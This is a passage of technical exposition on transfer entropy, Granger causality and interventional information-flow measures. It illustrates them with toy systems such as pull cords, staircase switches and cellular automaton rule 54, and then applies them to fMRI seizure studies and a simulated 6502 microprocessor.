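For the two lamps that copy a hidden coin, the transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit, but it falls to zero when conditioned on the coin as Z. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) found that transfer entropy indicates many nonexistent links in branching networks unless the analyst conditions on the right third series. In recordings of a sleeping patient, Schreiber found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, but he cautioned that both might be responding to a common trigger.

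If all the variables have a joint normal distribution, transfer entropy and Granger causality differ only by a constant factor. In *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved that the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances is exactly twice the transfer entropy, when both use natural logarithms. The predictive gain in bits in the earlier Granger test example was therefore a transfer entropy. With normally distributed data, replacing a Granger test with transfer entropy can't solve any of the problems described so far. Barnett and colleagues write that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously.

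Transfer entropy and Granger causality can differ when relationships are nonlinear. Transfer entropy then detects influences that a linear regression misses, but it is harder to estimate from limited data, and Barnett and colleagues knew of no general formula for judging its statistical significance.

### Information flow under intervention

*Information Flows in Causal Networks*, by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani (2006; journal publication 2008), proposed a counterpart to transfer entropy based on interventions. Ay and Polani compare it to how hydrologists trace water, by adding a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and looking for it downstream. One could similarly set X to random values unrelated to anything else in the system and look for those values in Y. But unlike dye, injected information can change how the system behaves, so they define information flow with a formula that uses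 interventional probabilities.

Let x be a value of X's past, y a value of Y's present, and s the values of the other variables that the analyst takes into account. In transfer entropy, s is Y's past. The two formulas are then

transfer entropy = Σ p(s) · p(x | s) · p(y | x, s) · log₂ [p(y | x, s) / m(y)],

information flow = Σ p(s) · p(x | do(s)) · p(y | do(x, s)) · log₂ [p(y | do(x, s)) / m(y)].

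In each line, m(y) is the probability of y for someone who doesn't know x. It is the average of the probability above it over all values of x, weighted by each value's probability in that line. As Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022) explain in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation*, both lines are conditional mutual informations with different probability distributions. For the two lamps, p(y | do(x, s)) is one half whatever x is. The fraction is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the flow is 0.

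The analyst has to choose which variables, s, to impose. To measure the direct influence of X on Y, s must at least block every indirect route from X to Y, which it does if it includes all of Y's other direct causes. The interventional probabilities can come from an experiment, a known rule, or sometimes passive data with the adjustment formula from the first section.

### A pull cord

A ceiling light with a pull cord is a simple logic gate. Let X be 1 if someone pulls the cord during a step and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the light is on. Each pull flips the light, so

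Y(t) = X(t−1) ⊕ Y(t−1),

where ⊕ is the exclusive-or: it gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a fair coin decides each pull, and the light is equally likely to start on or off.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, calculate the transfer entropy in this system. The light's past alone doesn't help to predict its next state, because the next pull is a coin toss. The record of pulls alone doesn't help either, because the light's starting state is unknown. Together, the two records determine the light's next state completely. Adding the record of pulls (X) to the light's past (Y) therefore reduces the uncertainty from one bit to zero, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit.

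A Granger test based on linear regression would not detect the cord's influence here, because a pull turns the light on as often as it turns it off and so is uncorrelated with the light's next state. Transfer entropy does detect it, and its value of one bit equals the interventional flow from X to Y if the light's last state is imposed.

### Two switches on a staircase

Many staircases have a light controlled by a switch at each end of the stairs. If X and Y are the positions of the switches and Z is the state of the light, which responds one step later, then Z(t) = X(t−1) ⊕ Y(t−1). Suppose a separate fair coin sets each switch at every step.

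| Switch X | Switch Y | Light Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The light Z is on half the time whichever position switch X is in, so the transfer entropy from X to Z is zero. The transfer entropy from Y to Z is zero for the same reason. Conditional on the other switch, each transfer entropy is one bit.

An experiment can fail in the same way. If someone sets X while Y goes on changing at random,

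P(Z = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Z = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 1/2.

Intervening on one variable at a time can miss an influence. A randomised trial of switch X that kept no record of Y would find no effect, however long it ran. Yet with Y held at 0, moving X from 0 to 1 always turns the light on, and with Y held at 1, the same movement always turns it off. The interventional flow from X to Z is therefore zero when only X is set and one bit when Y is also fixed.

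The exact zeros depend on the coins being fair. If Y is 1 nine times in ten, then setting X to 1 instead of 0 lowers the probability of light from 0.9 to 0.1. The transfer entropy from X to Z rises to 0.53 bits, about half of the 1 bit that X provides about Z when Y is known. The transfer entropy from Y to Z stays at zero because X is still a fair coin.

### Two cells that copy each other

Ay and Polani's example has the opposite problem. Two cells copy each other at every step, so X(t) = Y(t−1) and Y(t) = X(t−1). One cell, chosen at random, starts at 0 and the other at 1, so both alternate between 0 and 1. Each cell's own past predicts it perfectly, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, even though each cell determines the other's next value.

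The table shows the effect of setting X to 1 at step 3. The last row shows the same change in a different machine, where each cell inverts its own last value, whatever the other cell's value.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, undisturbed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y, undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y after the change, if the cells copy each other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y after the change, if each cell inverts itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

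Without the intervention, the two machines produce identical data, so no measure computed from the data alone can tell them apart. The interventional flow from X to Y is one bit in the first machine and zero in the second.

Ay and Polani give one bit as the flow when one imposes Y's entire past, but by their own formula this seems to hold only if one imposes Y's last value alone. Imposing the value before that too fixes X, which has copied it, and the flow drops to zero. So the result depends on what one imposes, even in a system this simple.

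One might dismiss the example as a freak of perfect copying. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, let each cell make occasional errors. X's past then helps a little in predicting Y, because it shows whether the latest copy went wrong. Their formulas give these values:

| Copying errors | Transfer entropy from X to Y | Information that Y receives from X |
|---|---|---|
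| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 1% | 0.06 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 10% | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |

As the copying gets less reliable, X has less control over Y, but the transfer entropy rises. Ranking these three pairs of cells by transfer entropy would therefore put the most weakly connected pair first and the most strongly connected pair last.

### Rule 54

The same effect occurs in a larger system. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, which all update at once. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, each known by a number. In rule 54, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1 and otherwise stays the same.

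From most starting rows, rule 54 soon produces a regular background with small patterns called gliders moving across it. When gliders collide they can change or destroy each other, and researchers have long described them as carrying information from one part of the row to another. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, measured how much each cell's left neighbour contributes to its next state:

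| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, given the cell's last 16 states ("apparent") | 0.080 bits |
| The same, with the right neighbour also included ("complete") | 0.193 bits |
| Complete transfer entropy, given only the cell's last state | 0.521 bits |
| Interventional information flow | 0.523 bits |

The size of the flow follows from the rule. The cell flips whenever the right neighbour is 1, whatever the left neighbour's value. When the right neighbour is 0, the left neighbour determines whether the cell flips. If the neighbours were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the left one would contribute one bit half of the time, or half a bit on average.

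The transfer entropy is much lower, mainly because of the background. Working through the rule for one strip of background, four cells wide and repeated along the row, gives this:

| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Cell 2 repeats the cycle 0, 0, 1, 1. Its last two states are enough to predict the next one, so its neighbours add no information and the transfer entropy from them to cell 2 is zero. But the cycle depends on the neighbours, because cell 2's last state alone cannot determine its next one: 0 is sometimes followed by 0 and sometimes by 1. Changing cell 1 from 0 to 1 at step 1 changes cell 2 from 0 to 1 at step 2.

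In a glider, a cell departs from its usual cycle, and the state of the neighbour on the side the glider comes from predicts this departure. The transfer entropy is therefore concentrated in the gliders. It reached 9.22 bits for single events, which means that an outcome that had seemed to have a chance of about 1 in 600 became certain once the neighbour's state was known. The interventional flow was about the same in the gliders as in the background, since every cell follows the same rule, and it never exceeded 1.07 bits.

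The third row of the first table shows that a long history accounts for most of the gap. The rule uses only the last state from a cell's own past. If the analyst includes just that state and the right neighbour, the result almost equals the interventional flow. Lizier and Prokopenko suggest this as the next best method when intervention is impossible, provided the analyst includes exactly the variables that the rule uses. An analyst who doesn't know the rule has to find those variables first.

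The apparent transfer entropy from a cell two places away, which can't influence the target within one step, looked much like that from the immediate neighbour. The complete transfer entropy, which takes the immediate neighbours into account, was zero, as it should be.

Even with the right variables, transfer entropy can miss a causal link if the data lack the necessary combinations of their values. Lizier and Prokopenko mention a short circuit that starts a fire only when something flammable is nearby. If the data never include a short circuit near flammable material, transfer entropy can't reveal the link between short circuits and fires.

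### Does anything flow?

Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that information transfer and causal effect are different, and that both are worth measuring. They recommend using interventional flow first, where possible, to find out which variables influence which, and then applying transfer entropy to those links to study how the system computes. On this view, the zero transfer entropy in the background and the high values in the gliders are both correct, because the background stores information and the gliders move it.

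James and colleagues reject the word "transfer". They define a flow from X to Y as information in Y that comes from X's past alone. In the pull-cord example, the transfer entropy from the cord to the light is one bit. But once the record of pulls is known, the light's own past also adds one bit. The light's state contains only one bit of information, so the cord and the light's past can't each be the sole source of that bit.

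Their explanation uses a method called partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010. It divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate the idea with letters. If two letters contain the same message, the information is redundant, since either letter is enough. If one letter is in code and the other explains the code, the information is synergistic, since neither is any use alone. Information that only one source carries is unique to it. Writing R for redundant, S for synergistic, and U₁ and U₂ for the unique parts,

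I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S,

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁ and I(X₁; Y | X₂) = U₁ + S.

Conditioning on X₂ therefore does more than subtract what X₂ already gives. It removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information in which the sources are the pasts of X and Y, so it equals the information unique to X's past plus the synergy. If no part can be negative, the totals determine the parts for three of the systems described so far:

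| System | Redundant | Unique to X | Synergistic | Transfer entropy | What setting X does to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull cord | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Decides whether the light flips |
| Cells that copy each other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Decides Y's next value |
| Lamps with a hidden coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Nothing |

James and colleagues suggest that the unique part might be a good measure of flow, if researchers could agree on how to compute it. In the last row, X's past provides one bit of unique information about Y even though X has no effect on Y, which is a problem for this suggestion if flow means influence. Removing the synergy corrects how transfer entropy divides credit for a prediction, but it doesn't show that the predictor has an effect.

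The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. James and colleagues don't object to transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, and Lizier and Prokopenko describe it as a measure of correlation, not of direct effect. Neither would use the figure of 0.080 bits to predict what happens when someone changes a cell. They still disagree about whether "transfer" is a reasonable name for the reduction. Like Granger's "cause", the name could mislead, because readers tend to imagine something moving from X to Y.

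James and colleagues also conjecture that interventional flow has the same fault. The staircase light supports this conjecture, since the flow is one bit from each switch although the light has only one bit of uncertainty. The fault matters for dividing that bit between the switches, but not for finding out which switches work, because both do. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) later proposed a version of conditional mutual information that fits the causal structure better and obeys a chain rule, so that contributions add up consistently.

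### Cutting a wire

Janzing and colleagues object to interventional flow for a different reason. Suppose someone links the two staircase switches so that they always move together. The light then never comes on. If switch X follows switch Y, imposing Y also fixes X, and the flow from X to the light is zero. If Y follows X, imposing Y leaves X free to vary, and the flow is one bit. The wiring from the switches to the light is the same in both cases, and so are the positions the switches take. Janzing and colleagues argue that the strength of a connection should depend only on those two things.

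They propose to measure strength by cutting the connection. Imagine that X sends its value to Z along a wire. Cut the wire, and feed the open end with random values that are as common as X's own values but unrelated to anything else. The causal strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's behaviour before and after the cut. If Y stands for the other causes of Z,

strength of X→Z = Σ p(x, y, z) · log₂ [p(z | x, y) / c(z | y)], where c(z | y) = Σ p(z | x′, y) · p(x′), summed over x′.

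If c used p(x′ | y) instead of p(x′), the result would be the conditional mutual information. The causal strength equals the conditional mutual information when X and Y are independent, as with the unlinked switches, and is at least as large otherwise.

When the switches are linked, the conditional mutual information is zero, because Y's position already shows X's. Cutting X's wire makes the light come on half the time, so the causal strength is one bit, regardless of which switch follows the other. For the copying cells, the causal strengths are the values in the right-hand column of the table of copying errors.

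Under this measure, the strengths of individual wires need not add up to their combined strength. Suppose a sender transmits the same bit along three wires, and the receiver takes a majority vote. Cutting any single wire makes no difference, because the other two still form a majority. Each wire therefore has a strength of zero, but the three together have a strength of one bit. Researchers who test one wire at a time could conclude that none of them matters. With the unlinked staircase switches, the individual strengths add up to more than the combined strength, since each wire has a strength of one bit and so do both together.

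Janzing and colleagues assume that the causal diagram is known and omits no common cause, and that we know how Z would respond even to combinations of inputs that never occur. They don't claim that every good measure must meet their requirements, since the right measure depends on what it is for.

### Why true links can look weak

Both the copying cells and the linked switches involve variables that carry much the same information. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, calculated how much this matters in ordinary linear systems. They considered a series X that drives a series Y one step later. They defined the response as the variance that X's typical fluctuations produce in Y, divided by the variance of the noise in Y. They measured Granger causality by the proportional rise in the error variance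 when the forecast leaves out X. The two are related by

Granger causality = response × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y at the same moment. With a correlation of 0.6, Granger causality is 36% lower than the response. In the model, X's influence makes Y partly a record of X, so Y's own past gets credit for some of what X does.

Cattafesta and colleagues also proved that including more series can only widen this gap. In a simulated chain of eight cells that passed disturbances downstream, the shortfall was 36.6% when the forecast included all the other cells. In a model fitted to brain scans, it averaged 73%. Including other series is the standard protection against a false link from a common cause, but it also makes the true links look weaker.

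Dividing by 1 − ρ² recovers the response in the two-series case, but only if the model contains every relevant variable. A regression on the two lamps alone would give X a large response, although X has no effect.

Runge, Heitzig and colleagues (2012) raise a related complaint in *Quantifying Causal Coupling Strength*. In their linear example, the transfer entropy between two series, X and Y, depended not only on the link between them but also on a third process and on how strongly one of the series followed its own past. Their method first identifies the direct causes of each series and then conditions on them. This leaves only the new randomness that enters X at one moment and reaches Y later. For many systems, the result depends only on the link and on the amount of noise in each series. But finding the direct causes from observations again requires assuming that no common cause is missing.

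### Decompositions up to 2026

A good way to separate unique information from synergy would settle part of the argument about transfer entropy. But with two sources and a target, there are generally four unknown parts and only three known quantities: the information about the target from each source and from both together. Researchers need an extra definition, usually of redundancy, and they haven't agreed on one. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals and show that several of the properties researchers want are incompatible.

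When the target records the results of two independent coin tosses, Williams and Beer's original definition assigns the tosses one bit of redundant information, although neither gives any information about the other. Later definitions avoid this problem but give up other properties. Some, for example, allow parts of the information to be negative, which their supporters interpret as misinformation.

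Two papers from November 2026 continue the search. Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, define synergy as the distance between the system's actual behaviour and the nearest blend of two simplified versions, each with only one source directly informing the target. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) examines a method that defines X's unique information as the smallest amount X gives about Y across all choices of other variables to include. Redundancy and synergy can't both be above zero in this method, so for a system that contains both, the method gives only the difference between them.

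Some decompositions, such as those in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) and *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025), are called causal but are calculated from observations. They can distinguish the pull cord from the lamps, whereas transfer entropy can't because it is one bit for both. But no method that uses only observations can distinguish the lamps from the rewired machine in which lamp Y copies lamp X.

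Other researchers decompose the effects of interventions instead. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) calls causes redundant if changing any one of them is enough to affect the outcome, and synergistic if they have to be changed together. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) sets all the sources at random, with every combination equally likely, and measures the information each source gives about the target on its own and the information they give only together.

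This second approach separates the three systems in the earlier table when applied to the last states of X and Y. The pull cord has one bit of synergy, the copying cells have one bit that is unique to X, and the lamps have nothing. The redundancy between the copying cells disappears because the random settings break the link between their values. However, the result includes situations the system never reaches by itself. The copying cells always differ when left alone, but they are the same in half of the random settings.

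## Brain recordings and a microprocessor

Most connected regions of the brain send signals to each other in both directions, so a map of the connections doesn't show where a particular burst of activity began. This matters for some epilepsy patients who don't respond to drugs, because a surgeon who hopes to remove the tissue where their seizures start must distinguish it from the regions the seizures spread to. David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, call such a source a "neural driver". Researchers who study perception also look for drivers, for example to find out whether a signal is travelling from the senses to higher regions or in the opposite direction.

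Scientists can seldom switch off part of a healthy person's brain to see what happens, so they rely heavily on recordings. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages hundreds or thousands of times a second, through electrodes on the head or inside the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow brain activity. It locates activity much better than electrodes on the head do, but its timing is poor. Neuroscientists have applied Granger tests and transfer entropy to both kinds of recording.

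### How a recording can reverse a lead

In adults, the fMRI signal lags behind neural activity by three to six seconds, according to *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging*. The lag varies between regions, and it would do little harm if it didn't. Suppose that region A excites region B after 50 milliseconds. If the blood response takes 5 seconds to peak in A and 4.5 seconds in B, the signal from B will peak 0.45 seconds before the signal from A. The recording reverses the true order because the blood responses differ by 0.5 seconds, ten times the delay between the neurons.

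But a slower blood response doesn't always mislead a Granger test. *On the sensitivity of Granger Causality to errors-in-variables, linear transformations and subsampling* (Anderson, Deistler and Dufour, 2017) proves that smoothing each series separately creates no false causality if the smoothing can be undone exactly from the present and past values of the smoothed series. A pure delay fails this condition, because undoing it would require future values. If Y follows X after two steps, but X is recorded three steps late and Y on time, the recorded Y leads the recorded X by one step.

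Slow sampling is a separate problem. An fMRI scanner typically takes less than one image per second, so it misses most of what happens between neurons. A small example shows how this can produce feedback. Let X partly repeat its own value from three steps earlier, and let Y copy X one step later:

X(t) = 0.8·X(t−3) + V(t) and Y(t) = X(t−1),

where V is unpredictable and has variance 1. Y has no influence on X. The table shows the error variance of forecasts one recorded step ahead.

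| Recording | Y from its own past | Y with X added | X from its own past | X with Y added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every second step | 1.64 | 1 | 1.64 | 1 |

The test correctly finds one-way causation from X to Y in the full record, but when half of the record is missing, X and Y seem to influence each other equally. This happens because forecasting X requires its value from three steps earlier, which is missing from the recording of X but copied in Y. Recording more data at the same slow rate would only make the false feedback more statistically significant.

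### Noise and mixed signals

Noise can also create false feedback. Suppose that X changes slowly, that Y again copies it one step later, and that the instrument records X with an error N:

X(t) = 0.95·X(t−1) + V(t), Y(t) = X(t−1) and recorded X(t) = X(t) + N(t).

V again has variance 1, and the recording of Y is exact. A good forecast of the recorded X depends on knowing the true current value of X. Every reading of X is noisy, but Y shows exactly what X was one step ago. Y's past therefore improves the forecast of the recorded X, although Y has no effect on X.

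| Variance of the noise | Y from its own past | Y with recorded X added | Recorded X from its own past | Recorded X with Y added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.55 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 13.17 | 11.82 |

In the last row, the noise varies about as much as X. Adding the recorded X reduces the error variance for Y by 9%, while adding Y reduces the error variance for the recorded X by 10%. A researcher who compared the two reductions to find the driver would choose Y.

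Anderson and colleagues give a general rule, extending 1978 work by the econometrician Paul Newbold. Noise in the series being predicted almost always creates false causality if the predictor depends on that series, but noise only in the predictor never does. In the example, a noisy recording of Y with an exact recording of X would produce no false feedback. They also prove that a little noise causes only a little distortion. This is reassuring for precise instruments, but the signal in fMRI is weak compared with the noise.

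Electrodes on the head have a further problem because each picks up a mixture of sources. Two electrodes might record the slow series X at the same instant, one exactly and the other with noise of variance 10. Adding the past of the exact recording reduces the error variance in predicting the noisy one from 13.17 to 11, but the noisy recording doesn't help predict the exact one. The test therefore indicates a one-way influence between two electrodes that have no connection or delay between them.

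Nolte, Ziehe and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Granger Causality and Phase Slope Index*, found that Granger causality could not properly distinguish such mixtures from real interactions. It also failed with unmixed noise when the sender's activity persisted much longer than the signal took to arrive, as in the example with the slow X. Their alternative measure is based on how the lag between two signals varies across frequencies, because a real delay leaves a pattern that simultaneous mixing does not. The measure rarely gives false positives but can miss nonlinear interactions.

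Even a clean signal from one region combines the activity of many neurons. Chicharro and Panzeri (2014), in *Algorithms of causal inference for the analysis of effective connectivity*, examined cases where the real interactions occur on a finer scale than the recordings capture. The results depended strongly on how closely coordinated the neurons within each region were. An apparent change in one region's influence on another might therefore come from a change within one of them.

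### Tests on simulated and real brains

Testing the methods on networks whose connections are known is the most direct way to find out how much these problems matter. The FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim*, published in 2011 by Stephen Smith and colleagues at Oxford, simulated fMRI data from 28 kinds of network, typically with 50 simulated subjects each. According to *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models*, each region had an input that switched on and off at random, staying on for about 2.7 seconds on average. A model of blood flow turned this activity into fMRI signals, and the timing of the blood response varied between regions by about half a second. Activity took only about 50 milliseconds to pass from one region to another.

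Several methods that ignored time order were good at finding which regions were connected. One was partial correlation, which measures how closely two regions vary together after allowing for all the others. Methods based on lags, including Granger causality, "perform very poorly", according to the project's summary. The direction of a connection was harder to find, and the most successful method for this, Patel's τ, doesn't use time order either.

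That success may not extend to other tests. *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* reused one of the simulations, which had 50 regions, and scored methods on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patel's τ scored 0.55, and the paper's own method scored 0.95. But the paper's method fits a model of neurons and blood flow much like the one that generated the data, an advantage it would not have in a real brain. The comparison may also be unfair to Patel's τ, which was designed to find the direction of connections already identified.

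David and colleagues tested Granger causality on the brains of rats from a strain that has seizures about once a minute at rest, each lasting 20 seconds on average. Earlier recordings from inside the brain had shown that the seizures begin in the part of the somatosensory cortex that receives touch signals from the face. The researchers also cite an unpublished experiment in which applying a neuron-silencing toxin to this area suppressed the seizures. This evidence is valuable because it comes from an intervention, whereas electrode recordings show only which region was active first.

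They scanned six rats every three seconds and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of five others. They focused on the cortical source and two deeper regions, the thalamus and the striatum. The table shows which region of each pair appeared to drive the other.

| Pair of regions | Granger causality, raw fMRI | Granger causality, corrected for blood flow | Electrodes in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
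| Cortex and striatum | Striatum | Cortex | Cortex |
| Cortex and thalamus | Neither | Cortex | Cortex |
| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum | Striatum | Neither |

The raw fMRI data pointed to the striatum as the source of the seizures, and the result for the striatum and the cortex was highly significant (p < 0.001). A surgeon who relied on this result would have operated in the wrong place. The true source, the cortex, appeared to respond late because its blood response was about 21 seconds wide, compared with 8.5 seconds in the striatum and 7 in the thalamus. In the electrode recordings, the first sharp spike peaked in the cortex 5.5 milliseconds before the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the striatum.

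The researchers corrected the fMRI data by estimating each region's blood response and working backwards to the neural activity that would have produced the signal. Granger causality then identified the cortex as the driver. Dynamic causal modelling, which fits models of neural activity and blood flow with different connections between regions and compares how well they explain the data, gave the same result.

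The correction worked well but not perfectly. The corrected data still showed the striatum driving the thalamus (p = 0.046), which the electrode recordings did not confirm. In two of the six rats, the best dynamic causal model had the striatum as the source, though in one of them its advantage over the other models was too small to be conclusive. Seizures are also a favourable test case, because they are strong, frequent and easy to time with an EEG. Brain activity while reading or remembering a face is much subtler, and estimates of the blood response are probably less reliable there.

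*Effective connectivity* (Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues, 2011) concludes that researchers can't discover causal influences between brain regions without a realistic model of how neural activity produces the recorded signal. Such a model can correct for distortions in the signal only as well as researchers understand them.

Better recordings would not solve every problem. Brain circuits keep working when their properties change considerably, partly because some of their mechanisms compensate for disturbances. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, discuss a study by Kispersky and colleagues in which Granger analysis failed because of these mechanisms. The thermostat similarly hid the effect of the heating by cancelling every change in temperature.

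### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

A computer chip lets researchers separate problems of measurement from problems of interpretation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers had reconstructed all 3,510 of the chip's transistors and their connections from microscope photographs. The simulation is accurate enough to start the console games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Researchers can read the state of every transistor at every moment and change any transistor they choose.

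For the Granger analysis, the researchers gave up some of this precision to get signals like those from an electrode among many neurons. They averaged the switching of the transistors within each of five areas of the chip and smoothed the result. The areas were two parts of the decoder, which interprets instructions, as well as the status bits, the registers and the accumulator, which hold intermediate results. The researchers then tested each pair of areas while accounting for the other three.

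| Result of the Granger analysis | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | Correct |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Correct |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate during Donkey Kong | Wrong, since they work independently |
| The accumulator has no influence on the registers during Pitfall | Wrong, since it does influence them |

The results therefore included both a false link and a missing one. The false link may have arisen because both parts of the decoder respond to the same instructions, which would make the instructions a common cause. The results also differed between games although the wiring was the same. This may be because different programs move information along different wires, which could explain a missing link but not a false link between parts that work independently.

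The study covered one chip, five areas and three games, and wasn't designed to estimate how often Granger causality goes wrong. The researchers describe their use of the methods as naive. A brain is very different from a processor, but the chip is in many ways easier to analyse because it has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts.

Jonas and Kording also ran the experiment that recordings can't replace, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors kept all three games from starting, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, so one might call them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

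These results correctly describe the effects of an intervention, but they don't explain what the removed transistors do. If someone removes one of the Donkey Kong transistors, Donkey Kong won't start, but the other two games will. Yet no transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong. Each helps perform a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and Donkey Kong needs that operation in circumstances that don't arise when the other games start. A fourth game might need it too.

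The 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter are just as hard to interpret. Some may do nothing while these games are starting, and others may have a backup. Removing one part at a time can't reveal a function that several parts can each perform, as in the earlier example of three wires and a majority vote.

Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from the removals if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, because they could then have connected each failure with that operation. Neuroscientists design simple tasks for the same reason, but even these involve attention, perception and movement. Intervening is the right way to find out whether a part matters, but to learn what it does, researchers also need to choose carefully which behaviour to observe.

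Some transistors would have misled a researcher who relied on prediction alone. Their activity varied strongly with the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to light of a certain brightness. Yet none of the five examples the researchers present is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. These transistors may simply have been more active at some stages of the game than at others.

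### Stokes and Purdon against Barnett, Barrett and Seth

In 2017 Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon of Massachusetts General Hospital published a critique of Granger causality in neuroscience that led to a sharp exchange. They made two complaints, one about how the measure is calculated and one about what it means.

The usual calculation fits one equation that includes X and another that leaves it out. Even if the first equation needs only a few lags, the second may need infinitely many. This happens with the noisy recording of the slow series X, where every earlier reading adds a little to the forecast. An analyst can include only finitely many lags, and the resulting errors can bias the estimate or make it unstable.

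In *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018) reply that earlier work had already solved this problem. One can derive the second equation from the first instead of fitting it to the data. They repeated one of the critics' examples 10,000 times, with 500 observations in each run, and the exaggerated errors disappeared. In *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, Stokes and Purdon (2017) accept the solution and regret having overlooked some of the earlier papers. They add that many researchers still fit the two equations separately, probably unaware of the problem.

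The second complaint is more fundamental. The Granger measure depends on the series that sends a signal and on the connection, but not on how the receiver responds afterwards. Suppose that

Y(t) = c·Y(t−1) + X(t−1) + E(t),

where X and E are unpredictable and have variance 1. The number c determines how the receiver Y behaves after a signal arrives.

| c | Effect on Y of adding one unit to X once, over four steps | Variance of Y | Error variance for Y, without and with X |
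|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 and 1 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | 10.5 | 2 and 1 |
| −0.9 | 1, −0.9, 0.81, −0.73 | 10.5 | 2 and 1 |

The effect ends after one step in the first row, fades slowly in the second, and makes Y swing back and forth in the third. The Granger measure is the same for all three. Stokes and Purdon object that neuroscientists often want to explain such swings, because rhythms are prominent in brain activity. A measure that doesn't reflect how the receiver responds can't explain why one region develops a rhythm and another doesn't.

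Barnett and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, which they say was already known. They argue that the objection misunderstands the purpose of Granger causality. Dynamic causal modelling is meant to describe the physical mechanism, but researchers can use it to compare only a limited number of hypotheses specified in advance. Granger causality measures the flow of information between signals and needs few assumptions about how the brain produces them, so it is better suited to exploring new data. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, had also described the two methods as complementary.

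Stokes and Purdon reply that the distinction is clear in theory but likely to be lost in practice, because scientists who find a "directed information flow" will want to interpret it as a mechanism. In *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* (2017), Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo otherwise defend the measure but agree that the historical name "causality" has contributed to problems of interpretation.

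Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument about calculation. They are also right that a measure of prediction doesn't fail merely because it isn't a model of a circuit. But this limits what a positive result can establish about the circuit, which a surgeon looking for the source of a seizure needs to understand. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge remaining problems with noise, slow sampling and the averaging of signals, any of which can change the apparent direction of flow.

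Granger causality can be useful even when it isn't interpreted as causation. *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram*, a study of 16 people under the anaesthetic propofol, found that Granger causality across the cortex fell abruptly when they stopped responding. If this drop proves reliable in individual patients, it could help anaesthetists monitor them even if nobody knows which region influences which.

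### Effect and mechanism

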